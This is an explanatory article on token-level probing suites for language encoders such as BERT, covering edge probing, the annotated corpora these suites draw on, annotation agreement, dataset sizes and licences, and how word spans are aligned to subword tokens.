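# Token-level probing suites: testing language encoders from parts of speech to inference

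## What token-level probing is and what the levels of language are

Token-level probing is a way to study what information a neural language model encodes about the individual words of a sentence. A researcher runs annotated text through a trained model, collects the numbers the model computes for each word, and trains a small classifier to predict the annotation from those numbers alone. If the classifier predicts well on new sentences, the numbers carry information about the annotation. A probing suite repeats this on the same model for many kinds of annotation, from parts of speech to inference between sentences.

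Research of this kind focuses heavily on English and on one family of models. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of language models. Of these articles, 69% cover only English. BERT, a model Google released in 2018, and its variants account for 58% of the results. The number of probing studies of BERT-style models in their database fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, possibly because researchers had become more aware of the method's limitations.

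### From text to contextual vectors

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, the units for which the model computes numbers. In older models a token was usually a whole word. Modern models mostly use subwords, which are pieces of words, so that a limited vocabulary can spell out any word. A common word typically stays whole, while a rare name may be split into two or three pieces. Human annotators label whole words, so researchers probing a model that uses subwords have to decide how to apply the word labels to them.

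Each token in the vocabulary has a word embedding, a fixed list of numbers (a vector) that is the same in every sentence. The model adds information about the token's position and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind BERT and most current language models, the central operation in a layer is self-attention. Xiao and Zhu (2023), in *Introduction to Transformers*, write it as a weighted sum:

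cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢₘhₘ

Here h₁ to hₘ are the vectors that enter the layer for the m tokens of the text, and cᵢ is the new vector at position i. The weights α add up to one and depend on how closely the vector at position i matches each of the others. A small network then transforms each new vector separately. Each layer therefore produces a separate contextual vector for every token, which also contains information from other tokens. In the smaller of the two original BERT models, which has 12 layers, each of these vectors consists of 768 numbers.

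*Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018) includes an example of why context matters. In "Sarah bought herself a book" the pronoun is reflexive, and in "Sarah herself bought a book" it only adds emphasis. A Spanish translation needs *se* for the first and *misma* for the second. The word embedding of "herself" is identical in both sentences, so distinguishing the two uses requires a contextual vector.

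### The frozen encoder and the probe

Probing researchers call the model under study the encoder. The term covers BERT-style models, which use the words on both sides of a token, and left-to-right models such as GPT, which use only the preceding words. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, used a procedure that has since become standard. They trained a translation system, froze its encoder so that its weights (the numbers learned in training) no longer changed, and then trained a classifier on the vectors the encoder produced for each word.

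That classifier is the probe. In its simplest form it is linear, and Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, give the formula:

p = softmax(W h + b)

The vector h comes from one layer of the encoder. The matrix W has one row of weights for each possible label, and b has one constant per label. Multiplying W by h and adding b gives each label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With 34 word-class tags and vectors of 768 numbers, W holds 26,112 weights, compared with roughly 110 million in the smaller BERT model. Training adjusts only W and b. Alain and Bengio, who worked on image classifiers, compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because a probe measures the network without influencing it. Many language studies use a somewhat larger probe with one hidden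 layer.

In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov defines the framework more formally. The encoder is a function f, its output at layer l for an input x is f_l(x), and the probe g maps f_l(x) to a linguistic property. The probe's score can't be attributed to the encoder alone, because it also depends on the encoder's training data, the probe, and the probe's training data.

### One sentence, seven levels

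In this field, a level is a kind of linguistic structure that annotators can mark in a text. For example, they could mark such structure in the sentence "Nokia sold the factory because it needed money", followed by "Nokia needed money".

| Level | What receives a label | Labels in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Word class | each word | *Nokia*: proper noun; *sold*, *needed*: past-tense verb; *the*: determiner; *factory*, *money*: noun; *because*: subordinating conjunction; *it*: pronoun |
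| Constituents | each phrase | *the factory*: noun phrase; *because it needed money*: subordinate clause; everything after *Nokia*: verb phrase |
| Dependencies | a word and the word it depends on | *Nokia*–*sold*: subject; *factory*–*sold*: object; *needed*–*sold*: adverbial clause; *it*–*needed*: subject; *money*–*needed*: object |
| Entities | each name | *Nokia*: organisation |
| Semantic roles | a verb and each of its arguments | *sold*: *Nokia* is the agent, *the factory* the thing sold, the *because* clause the cause; *needed*: *it* is the one in need, *money* the thing needed |
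| Coreference | a pair of expressions | *Nokia* and *it*: same thing; *the factory* and *it*: different things |
| Inference | a pair of sentences | the first sentence entails the second |

Constituents and dependencies are two ways to describe the same syntax. Constituents group words into nested phrases, while dependencies link each word directly to the word that governs it.

Semantic roles look like a repetition of subject and object until the two come apart. In "The factory sold quickly", the factory is the grammatical subject but remains the thing sold. Annotators use numbered labels for this, and Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, define ARG0 as the agent and ARG1 as the patient, the participant that undergoes the action. (One example sentence in their paper glosses ARG1 as "Agent", which conflicts with that definition.)

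Replacing "money" with "maintenance" in the first sentence makes "it" most naturally refer to the factory. The labels for word class, constituents, dependencies, entities and semantic roles all stay the same, so only knowledge about firms and factories can distinguish the two readings. The inference changes with the pronoun's referent, since "Nokia needed maintenance" does not follow from the new sentence.

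Inference data usually include two labels besides entailment. "Nokia kept the factory" would be a contradiction, and "Nokia sold the factory to a rival" would be neutral, because the first sentence does not identify the buyer. All three labels apply to a pair of sentences rather than to any particular word. A token-level method can use them only if researchers adopt a convention, such as giving the pair's label to every token in it.

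### Where the order of the levels comes from

Researchers commonly speak of these levels as a hierarchy, with word class at the bottom. The order comes from language software, which traditionally worked as a pipeline. One program assigned word classes, a parser used them to build the syntactic structure, and later programs drew on the output of earlier ones. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, list the steps as word class, parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference, and argue that BERT's layers reflect the same order. Inference was not on that list, but researchers place it at the top because it seems to draw on all the levels below.

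Part of this hierarchy holds by definition. In a parse tree, "factory" is a noun inside the noun phrase "the factory", which is inside a verb phrase, which is inside the sentence. Each step up covers at least as many words as the one before. Dependencies and entities don't contain one another in this way. A reader can often recognise "Nokia" as an organisation from the name alone, without parsing anything. Entity recognition therefore comes after parsing more because of how people built systems than because of how hard the task is.

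The boundaries between levels are loose too. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, placed verb tense and noun number among their semantic tasks, and conceded that the line between syntax and semantics is "somewhat arbitrary". Graichen and colleagues treat negation as a syntactic phenomenon, but point out that another research group classifies it as reasoning. The order of the levels is therefore a convention of the field, and whether an encoder processes language in that order is an empirical question.

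### Sentence vectors, minimal pairs and fine-tuning

Much early probing worked on a single vector for the whole sentence. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether such vectors preserve a sentence's length, its words and their order. Conneau and colleagues extended the approach to ten tasks. Their task of predicting the main verb's tense shows the approach's main weakness. The target verb forms in the test set were never targets in training, which should have prevented a classifier from memorising verbs. Yet a simple classifier that used only word counts, with no encoder, reached 77.7%, where guessing gives 50%. It could do this because in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. In the Nokia example, a vector that recorded only "needed" would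 still yield the right answer for "sold".

A sentence vector thus confounds information about a word with information from elsewhere in the sentence. Tenney, Xia and colleagues gave this as a reason for probing token vectors directly. Their probe for "sold" would receive only the vector at "sold". This does not remove the influence of other words, since self-attention may already have mixed the tense of "needed" into that vector. The token-level design establishes where in the sentence the information is available, but tracing its source requires further comparisons.

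Behavioural tests examine the model's output without an extra classifier. A common form is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one critical word. Graichen and colleagues cite "Many girls insulted themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". A model that handles English pronouns well should give the first a higher probability. Such a test shows what the model does, but not which layer or position holds the information. Probing can locate the information, but it doesn't directly show whether the model uses it. Belinkov stresses that the probe and the encoder learn in separate steps, so a probe can find a property that the encoder doesn't use in its own predictions.

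Probing and fine-tuning both use labelled data, but fine-tuning also continues to train the encoder's own weights, usually to get the best possible score on a task. This changes the vectors, so the score no longer shows what the encoder contained beforehand. Tenney, Xia and colleagues kept GPT frozen for their probes, although its developers had fine-tuned it. They acknowledged that some information may be hard to reach without fine-tuning, which makes a low probe score weak evidence that the information is absent. The two methods can also give different results about which layers matter. Belinkov reports that Tamkin and colleagues (2020) found such a mismatch when they randomised the weights of particular layers and then fine-tuned the model.

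### From single levels to a suite

The first token-level studies covered one or two levels at a time. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) probed the hidden vectors of translation systems for syntactic information. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues tested word class and morphology (features such as number and gender that show in a word's form). They found the first layer of a two-layer encoder more informative than the second, even though the second layer improved translation.

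Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues then compared word class with semantic tags, which separate cases such as the two uses of "herself". For four of five target languages, semantic tagging was most accurate at the fourth and highest layer. The differences were small. With Arabic as the target language, accuracy rose from 87.9% at the first layer to 88.3% at the fourth. On word class, the probes reached about 92%, no better than a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag.

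Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018) found a clearer gradient in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* when they predicted each word's class and the labels of the three phrases above it in the parse tree. In a network trained to label semantic roles, word class was easiest to predict from layer one, the immediate phrase from layer two, and the two larger phrases from layer three. All these labels came from one corpus and one kind of tree.

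Comparing results across levels was harder. The word-class and semantic-tag results of Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues come from different corpora, one with 34 tags and the other with 66, so the gap between 92% and 88% is weak evidence of which kind of information the encoder holds more of. None of these studies probed coreference or semantic roles. A researcher who wanted to know whether encoders represent syntax better than meaning, or nearby relations better than distant ones, would have had to combine scores from different encoders, probes and metrics.

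Tenney, Xia and colleagues responded with edge probing, which uses one probe architecture and one metric for eight kinds of task. Each task is a question about one or two given spans of a sentence. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) built a suite of nine tasks, ranging from parts of speech to inference, in which every token has a label. They used it to probe an encoder throughout its training.

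## The corpora and what their annotations record

Tenney and colleagues and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues built their suites entirely from existing corpora, collections of human-annotated text that other teams had made mainly to train and test language software. Both suites use OntoNotes 5.0 and the English Web Treebank, and each adds several smaller corpora. A probe can learn only the distinctions that annotators marked, in the kinds of text they read, so the origin of each corpus limits what a score can mean.

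### OntoNotes 5.0

*OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Pradhan and colleagues, 2012) describes the corpus as joint work by BBN Technologies and four universities: Brandeis, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Southern California. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it. The corpus also has Chinese and Arabic parts, but only the English part is relevant here.

The English texts come from six kinds of source. Newswire supplies about 625,000 words, web text 300,000, broadcast news and broadcast conversation 200,000 each, telephone calls 120,000, and English translations of the Old and New Testaments 300,000. *Towards Robust Linguistic Analysis Using OntoNotes* (Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues, 2013) counts seven genres because it separates magazine articles from newswire. Much of the English outside the Bible is also translated. One 200,000-word block of web text includes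 55,000 words translated from Arabic and 75,000 from Chinese.

The labels for parts of speech and constituents both come from the OntoNotes treebank, a collection of parse trees. It follows the guidelines of the Penn Treebank, which the University of Pennsylvania began in 1989. OntoNotes took most of its *Wall Street Journal* trees from the Penn Treebank and made new ones for broadcast news. The two sets differ slightly because revised guidelines added a label for word groups inside a noun phrase, such as "car factory" in "car factory workers". Annotators used the label in the broadcast news, but Weischedel and colleagues report that adding it to 300,000 words of older newspaper text would have cost too much. Whether a phrase carries the label therefore depends partly on its genre.

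The entity layer has 18 types. Eleven cover names of people, nationalities and other groups, facilities, organisations, countries and cities, other locations, products, events, works of art, laws and languages. The other seven cover values: dates, times, percentages, sums of money, quantities, ordinals and cardinals. A probe can therefore get part of its entity score by recognising "first" or "%", which requires no knowledge of the world.

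Semantic roles follow PropBank (Proposition Bank), which defines numbered roles separately for each verb. For "offer", ARG0 makes the offer, ARG1 is the thing offered and ARG2 is the recipient. A rule-based program proposed the roles and annotators corrected its output. The annotation covers 88% of the English verbs, but the share ranges from 99% in the biblical text to 11% in a set of individually selected web sentences.

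For coreference, a program first extracted every noun phrase from the parse trees. Annotators then linked the expressions that refer to the same thing within a document, and could add expressions the program had missed. Verbs can be linked too, as when sales "grew" and the next sentence mentions "the strong growth". The project split documents that were too long to annotate whole, such as transcripts of entire talk shows, and made no links between the parts.

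### How far the OntoNotes annotators agreed

The project aimed for at least 90% agreement between annotators on every layer. It enforced this most clearly in the word-sense layer, which neither suite uses. Two annotators tested the proposed senses of a word on 50 sentences, and if they agreed on fewer than 90%, a linguist revised the senses before the work continued.

Annotators found coreference harder. In *CoNLL-2011 Shared Task*, Pradhan, Ramshaw and colleagues (2011) measured agreement between pairs of annotators using the MUC score, an F1 score over coreference links where 100 means full agreement.

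| Genre | Between two annotators | Each annotator against the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Magazine | 78.4 | 83.2 and 88.8 |
| Broadcast news | 78.6 | 83.5 and 89.4 |
| Newswire | 80.9 | 85.2 and 88.3 |
| Web | 85.9 | 92.2 and 91.2 |
| Broadcast conversation | 86.7 | 91.6 and 93.7 |

These figures show that careful readers often linked different expressions, but they don't strictly show that the layer missed its target, because the MUC score isn't a simple percentage of matching decisions. Pradhan and colleagues sorted about 15,000 disagreements by cause. Annotator error accounted for 26%, and a third person who settled disagreements usually caught it. Genuine ambiguity accounted for 25%, often because "this" or "that" had no clear antecedent. In such cases the final label records one defensible reading, and a probe that predicts another is marked wrong. Another 11% arose because one annotator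 took an expression as generic and the other didn't.

### What OntoNotes leaves unmarked

OntoNotes stores coreference as chains, each linking two or more mentions of the same thing. An expression that corefers with nothing is left unmarked. In "Nokia sold the factory because it needed money", annotators would link "Nokia" and "it". If the document doesn't mention the factory elsewhere, they would leave "the factory" unmarked. Because the corpus doesn't label any pairs as non-coreferent, Tenney and colleagues had to create such examples by pairing mentions that the annotators hadn't linked.

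A missing link also doesn't always mean that two expressions refer to different things. In "New York is a large city", the guidelines don't link "New York" and "a large city", because the verb already connects them. They allow a link to "United States" in "the United States policy" but not to "American" in "the American policy", since adjectives don't count. When an article mentions "parents" in general three times, each mention starts its own chain with the pronouns that follow it. In *CoNLL-2012 Shared Task*, Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues (2012) justify such limits by pointing out that earlier corpora had tried to cover many kinds of coreference, including some that people can't annotate consistently.

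Coverage also differs between layers, because the project's priorities changed over the years. Pradhan and colleagues (2013) count 2.6 million English words with parse trees, 2.0 million with entity names and 1.7 million with coreference. The OntoNotes sentences in the edge-probing suite contain about 2.7 million tokens, so many of these sentences must lack name or coreference annotation. The gaps matter little in edge probing, which uses only marked spans. The nine-task suite starts from the same number of sentences but labels every token, so a name in an unannotated document would count as an ordinary word unless the researchers had removed that document. The corpus documentation by Weischedel and colleagues is inconsistent about where the gaps are. One passage lists names among the layers for the New Testament, and a later passage omits them.

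Some levels are missing altogether. OntoNotes has no dependency annotation, no classification of relations between nouns and no sentence pairs labelled for inference.

### The English Web Treebank

Both suites take their dependencies from the English Web Treebank. The original release, *English Web Treebank* (Bies, Mott and colleagues, 2012), has constituent trees. The suites use the version from Universal Dependencies, a project that applies one scheme of dependency relations to many languages. According to Universal Dependencies, the treebank has 254,830 words in 16,622 sentences, taken from weblogs, newsgroups, emails, reviews and Yahoo! answers.

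A program converted the constituent trees into an older dependency scheme, and annotators then corrected the result by hand to fit the new one. According to Universal Dependencies' *UD English EWT*, one person annotated most of the sentences and a second person checked only a limited portion. Universal Dependencies' *UD English*, the notes to a 2016 release, reports agreement of about 96% on that portion. If both people corrected the same automatic trees, some of this agreement comes from the conversion program, because their annotations would match wherever neither person changed anything.

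The notes to the November 2025 release in Universal Dependencies' *UD English EWT* list many free relatives (clauses such as "what she bought" in "I like what she bought") that the treebank still wrongly analyses as questions. A probe that analyses such a clause correctly would lose points.

### The Stanford NLI corpus

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues published the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus in 2015. Each example has a premise, which is an existing photo caption, and a hypothesis. Crowd workers received a caption and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each label. For "A woman is playing a violin on a street corner", a worker might write "A person is making music" as an entailment, "The woman is a professional musician" as neutral and "The woman is asleep" as a contradiction.

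Captions help make contradiction well defined because both sentences describe the same scene. Two sentences from unrelated articles could both be true because they concern different people. However, captions are mostly short descriptions of visible things and actions, so they seldom cover events such as a firm selling a factory because it needs money.

The OntoNotes annotators labelled existing text, as is usual, whereas the crowd workers started from a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. As a result, the three labels are about equally common by design, and the workers' writing habits can give a label away, as when they use a negation to produce a contradiction.

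### The smaller corpora

Tenney and colleagues add four small datasets about meaning. Two contain semantic proto-roles, which replace a single role such as "agent" with separate properties. In "Mary pushed John", annotators judge whether Mary was aware of the event, whether John changed state, and so on, and several properties can hold at once. SPR1 annotates sentences from the Penn Treebank, and SPR2 annotates sentences from the English Web Treebank. SemEval 2010 Task 8, from a public competition, labels the relation between two marked nouns in sentences from the web. It has nine relations, such as cause and effect, which become 19 classes when each is counted in both directions and a label is added for everything else. The fourth dataset, Definite Pronoun Resolution, contains pronouns that grammar alone can't resolve, like "it" in the Nokia sentence.

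Müller-Eberstein and colleagues add five corpora, of which the Stanford NLI corpus is by far the largest. The Parallel Meaning Bank is a multilingual corpus of translations in which each word has one of 69 semantic tags meant to hold across languages. SST-2, a two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, labels text from film reviews as positive or negative. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, pairs questions with Wikipedia passages in which the answer is marked. 20 Newsgroups consists of messages from 20 online discussion groups, with each message labeled by group. The suite uses a version without the headers that state the topic.

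The last three corpora record something other than linguistic structure. In 20 Newsgroups, for example, each label applies to a whole message, and the suite assigns it to the message's tokens. No annotator marked which words show that a message is about motorcycles.

### Sizes and label counts

The table below combines figures from Müller-Eberstein and colleagues and Tenney and colleagues. The fourth column counts sentences or, for tasks with longer inputs, whole texts or text pairs, unless another unit is given. The last column applies only to edge probing and counts the words, spans or pairs that a probe must label.

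| Task | Corpus | Classes | Train / development / test | Items to label in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | OntoNotes 5.0 | 48 or 51 | 115,812 / 15,680 / 12,217 | 2.1 million |
| Constituents | OntoNotes 5.0 | 30 | as above | 1.9 million |
| Entities | OntoNotes 5.0 | 18 | as above | 128,000 |
| Coreference | OntoNotes 5.0 | 2 | as above | 248,000 |
| Semantic roles | OntoNotes 5.0 | 66 | 253,000 / 35,000 / 24,000 verbs with their roles | 599,000 |
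| Dependencies | English Web Treebank | 36 or 49 | 12,543 / 2,001 / 2,077 | 204,000 |
| Proto-roles | SPR1 | 18 | 3,800 / 513 / 551 | 7,600 |
| Proto-roles | SPR2 | 20 | 2,200 / 291 / 276 | 4,900 |
| Hard pronouns | Definite Pronoun Resolution | 2 | 1,800 / 949 / 379 pairs | 1,800 |
| Relations | SemEval 2010 Task 8 | 19 | 6,900 / 1,100 / 2,700 | 6,900 |
| Semantic tags | Parallel Meaning Bank | 69 | 7,745 / 1,174 / 1,053 | – |
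| Inference | Stanford NLI | 3 | 550,152 / 10,000 / 10,000 | – |
| Sentiment | SST-2 | 2 | 67,349 / 872 / 1,821 | – |
| Question answering | SQuAD | 2 | 87,599 / 10,570 / – | – |
| Topic | 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 9,051 / 2,263 / 7,532 | – |

The inference probe has about 44 training examples for each training sentence in the dependency probe. Tasks from the same corpus also differ in their number of examples. The OntoNotes training sentences contain 2.1 million words to classify but only 128,000 entities, about one per sentence.

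Two suites can also report different numbers of classes for the same corpus. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues have 36 dependency relations and Tenney and colleagues have 49, probably because Universal Dependencies allows subtypes, which researchers can keep or merge into the broader relation. For example, "obl:tmod" marks an expression of time within the broader relation "obl". The gap between 48 and 51 word classes is harder to explain, since the sentence counts match. In either case, scores from the two suites don't come from exactly the same task.

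Even the reported numbers of examples aren't always reliable. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, list 207,830 coreference pairs for training, compared with 248,000 in Tenney and colleagues' edge-probing paper. They also list 255,133 entities in the development set, compared with about 20,000 in the edge-probing paper. The larger figure looks like a copying error, because it matches the number of constituents. The papers also differ on which of the hard-pronoun development and test sets has 949 pairs and which has 379.

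OntoNotes, at least, has a standard division, which follows the pattern Pradhan and colleagues set in 2011. They kept the customary division of the *Wall Street Journal*, with sections 2 to 21 for training and section 23 for testing. They divided most other sources by the last digit of each file's number, with 1 to 8 for training, 0 for development and 9 for testing. Each document therefore falls entirely into one part, and every genre with enough files appears in all three.

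### Why a suite has to mix corpora

Annotating a large corpus on many levels is expensive, and even the OntoNotes project, with its five partners, couldn't apply every layer to every document. Inference also requires sentence pairs that someone has to write or collect, because ordinary text rarely places a sentence next to another that it entails or contradicts.

A suite that spans the levels from word class to inference must therefore combine different texts, guidelines and annotators. In both suites, constituents are labelled in a large training set of news, talk shows and scripture, and dependencies in a small one of emails and reviews. Comparing results on the two would therefore compare texts and training set sizes as well as descriptions of syntax. Annotations can be inconsistent even under a shared scheme. Universal Dependencies' *UD for English* says that its English treebanks can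 differ because separate teams built them at different times, often with different conversion tools.

Researchers could reduce the mixture of corpora. PropBank now offers updated semantic roles for both OntoNotes and the English Web Treebank, so a suite could probe semantic roles, dependencies and the proto-roles from the second dataset on the same web sentences. Researchers could also convert the OntoNotes trees into dependencies automatically, but the labels would lack the manual correction that the English Web Treebank received, and a probe might partly learn the converter's rules. Neither option supplies inference labels.

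### Licences and later releases

The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which distributes language data to researchers, released OntoNotes 5.0 in October 2013. *OntoNotes Release 5.0*, the catalogue entry by Weischedel, Palmer and colleagues (2013), describes it as the project's final release. The corpus is available only from the LDC, under a user agreement. Software libraries work around this by separating the annotations from the text. AllenNLP directs users to one source for conveniently formatted annotations and to the LDC for the corpus itself. Ray Choudhury and Kalra promised to publish all their probing datasets except the licensed ones. A probing team can share its code, but others need their own copy of OntoNotes to repeat the work on word class, constituents, entities, roles or coreference.

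The dependency task is easier to reproduce. The original English Web Treebank also requires an LDC agreement, but the Universal Dependencies version has a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA 4.0), which lets anyone copy and adapt the data if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms.

This version also keeps changing. Tenney and colleagues used release 2.2, and the treebank's page at Universal Dependencies lists release 2.18. Maintainers changed the label set between the two. The notes to release 2.17 describe a separate feature for expressions of time, which earlier releases labelled "obl:tmod" or "nmod:tmod". A team that downloads the current treebank will therefore train its probe on somewhat different relations from those in the published suites.

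## Probing spans and pairs of spans

Edge probing, which Tenney and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns every kind of annotation into the same task of deciding which labels apply to one or two given spans of a sentence. Their code is part of jiant, a software toolkit for experiments with language models. The *Edge Probing* documentation in jiant adds some details that the paper omits and corrects some that it gives.

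### The labelled edge

Parse trees, semantic roles and coreference chains are all graphs, with labeled connections, or edges, between words or phrases. Edge probing splits these graphs into single edges. The probe labels each edge separately, so it can't use its answer for one edge to label another.

Formally, a sentence is a list of tokens T = [t₀, t₁, …, tₙ], and a labelled edge has three parts:

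{s⁽¹⁾, s⁽²⁾, L}

The first span, s⁽¹⁾ = [i, j), starts at token i and ends just before token j. The second span has the same form, but some tasks don't use it. L is a set of zero or more labels from the task's list. Token numbering starts at zero, so in "Nokia sold the factory because it needed money", "Nokia" is [0, 1) and "the factory" is [2, 4). The table shows how the eight task types fit this format. The last row uses an example from the paper, "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure".

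| Task type | Span one | Span two | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | *factory* [3, 4) | – | noun |
| Constituents | *the factory* [2, 4) | – | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | *Nokia* [0, 1) | *sold* [1, 2), the word it depends on | subject |
| Entities | *Nokia* [0, 1) | – | organisation |
| Semantic roles | *sold* [1, 2) | *the factory* [2, 4) | ARG1, the thing sold |
| Coreference | *Nokia* [0, 1) | *it* [5, 6) | true |
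| Proto-roles | *sold* [1, 2) | *Nokia* [0, 1) | several properties, such as awareness |
| Relations | *burst* [1, 2) | *pressure* [8, 9) | cause and effect, with span two as the cause |

Tenney and colleagues used two datasets for coreference and two for proto-roles, so the eight task types produce ten scores. The suite does not include inference, since both spans lie in a single sentence.

### From vectors to labels

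The probe starts from the contextual vectors of a frozen encoder. For BERT and GPT, Tenney and colleagues tried two ways of obtaining one vector per token. The first, which they call "cat", joins the top layer's vector to the word embedding. The second, "mix", takes a weighted sum over all layers. For the smaller BERT, with 12 layers, the sum is:

eᵢ = γ (s₀h₀,ᵢ + s₁h₁,ᵢ + … + s₁₂h₁₂,ᵢ)

Here h₀,ᵢ is the word embedding of token i, and h₁,ᵢ to h₁₂,ᵢ are its vectors from the 12 layers. Training sets the weights s and the overall scale γ separately for each task, so each probe can give more weight to the layers most useful for its task.

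A linear projection then shortens every vector to 256 numbers:

eᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾eᵢ + b⁽ᵏ⁾

The index k is 1 for the first span and 2 for the second. The two spans have separate matrices because the probe may need different information from a verb than from its argument. With vectors of 768 numbers, each matrix has 196,608 weights, more than seven times as many as a linear probe for 34 word classes. Tenney and colleagues nevertheless describe their design as having limited expressive power.

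Spans differ in length, but the next step needs an input of fixed size. Attention pooling solves this with a weighted average. The probe computes a score zᵢ for each token in the span by multiplying its projected vector by a learned vector of weights. A softmax turns the scores into weights aᵢ, and the span's vector is

r = Σ aᵢeᵢ, summed over the tokens in the span.

Suppose "the" scores 0.2 and "factory" scores 1.6. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.2 and 0.8, so the vector for "the factory" consists mostly of the vector for "factory". In a span of one token, that token has a weight of 1, so its vector is unchanged.

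For a task with two spans, the probe concatenates the two pooled vectors into one list of 512 numbers. A two-layer network processes this list into a vector h, and an output layer gives each label ℓ its own probability:

p(ℓ) = σ(W h + b)ℓ, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function σ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. Unlike softmax probabilities, these values need not sum to 1, so several labels can be likely at once, as the proto-role tasks require. Tenney and colleagues chose the sigmoid for the other tasks so that they could analyse each label separately.

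Training minimises binary cross-entropy. For one edge, with y(ℓ) = 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't, this is

−Σ [y(ℓ) log p(ℓ) + (1 − y(ℓ)) log(1 − p(ℓ))], summed over all labels.

The probe thus makes 66 yes-or-no decisions for each argument of a verb, one for each label in the semantic role task. A probe that rejected all 66 labels would usually be right about 65 of them. Tenney and colleagues therefore report micro-F1, which pools all decisions but gives no credit for correct rejections, so a probe that rejects everything scores zero.

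### What reaches the probe from the rest of the sentence

The probe pools only the vectors inside the given spans. When it labels the role of "the factory", it receives the vectors at positions 1 to 3, but not those at positions 4 to 7 or the text itself. If it uses information from "because it needed money", the encoder must have already carried that information into the vectors at positions 1 to 3.

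*Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein, 2021) illustrates the reasoning with "the Met is closing soon". In lower case, "met" could be a museum or the past tense of "meet", and only the neighbouring words "the" and "is" mark it as a noun. If a probe given only the vector at "met" predicts "noun", the vector should contain some information about those neighbours. A single correct prediction could still be due to chance or a pattern learned from the training labels, so the argument needs many examples and a comparison with vectors that contain no context.

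The restriction is also weaker for long spans. A constituent can be a clause or a whole sentence, and for a whole sentence the probe pools the vectors at every position.

### Given spans and generated negatives

The probe is given gold spans, taken from the human annotation. A system that analyses raw text must first discover that "the factory" is a phrase and "Nokia" a name, but the probe only has to label them. Tenney and colleagues used gold spans to isolate individual phenomena and keep one metric for all tasks, and they warn that the scores aren't comparable with those of systems that also find the spans. Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023), in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, point out that providing the spans makes tasks such as semantic role labelling much easier.

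Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, added two tasks that partly test whether a probe can find spans. In constituent detection, the probe must distinguish real constituents from random spans of the same length. In mention detection, it must distinguish expressions that take part in coreference from five times as many random spans. Attention pooling was among the best methods for deciding whether two mentions corefer, but did worse than a plain average at detecting mentions. A probe that labels spans well may therefore be poorly suited to finding them.

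Dependencies show a similar contrast between finding relations and naming them. Ray Choudhury and Kalra included a task from another group's suite in which the probe decides whether two words are linked. They used only test items that a probe couldn't answer by memorising the training data. On the English Web Treebank, probes with one hidden layer scored 79.3% with BERT and 72.7% with a randomly initialised copy. When the probes had to name the relation between words already known to be linked, they scored 80.6% and 42.4%. A yes-or-no question allows a smaller gap than a choice among dozens of relations, but the contrast still suggests that high scores on naming relations are weak evidence about finding them.

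For coreference, Tenney and colleagues also had to generate negative examples, which OntoNotes lacks. They formed all pairs of marked mentions and counted every pair without a coreference link as negative. In the Nokia sentence, "Nokia" and "it" form a positive pair. If the document refers to the factory again elsewhere, "the factory" is also a marked mention and forms a negative pair with each of the other two.

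This procedure produces many more negatives than positives. Ray Choudhury and Kalra found that 78.33% of the test pairs are negative, so a probe could reach that accuracy by always predicting the negative label. jiant computes F1 for the positive label alone, which gives such a probe a score of zero. A probe that always predicted the positive label would score about 36.

The jiant documentation also settles the disagreements about the size of the coreference and hard-pronoun data. It says that several entries in the edge-probing paper's table are wrong, and its corrected counts for these two tasks match those of Ray Choudhury and Kalra.

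### Matching words to subwords

Annotators marked spans over treebank words, but each encoder tokenizes text in its own way. Tenney and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "I don't like pineapples."

| Tokeniser | Tokens | Span of *pineapples* |
|---|---|---|
| Treebank | I · do · n't · like · pineapples · . | [4, 5) |
| Moses (used for CoVe) | I · do · n · 't · like · pineapples · . | [5, 6) |
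| Subwords | i · do · n't · like · pinea · pples · . | [4, 6) |

(The paper prints the last span as [5, 7), which would cover "pples" and the full stop.)

Their program moves each span automatically by means of Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. It works in four steps:

1. It joins the encoder's tokens with spaces to form a new string.
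2. It aligns the characters of this string with those of the original text by finding the cheapest sequence of edits.
3. It links an encoder token to a treebank token if any of their characters align. In matrix form this is A = U Ã Vᵀ, where Ã aligns the characters of the two strings, and U and V record which characters belong to which token.
4. It collects all encoder tokens linked to the annotated span and takes the first and last of them as the ends of the new span.

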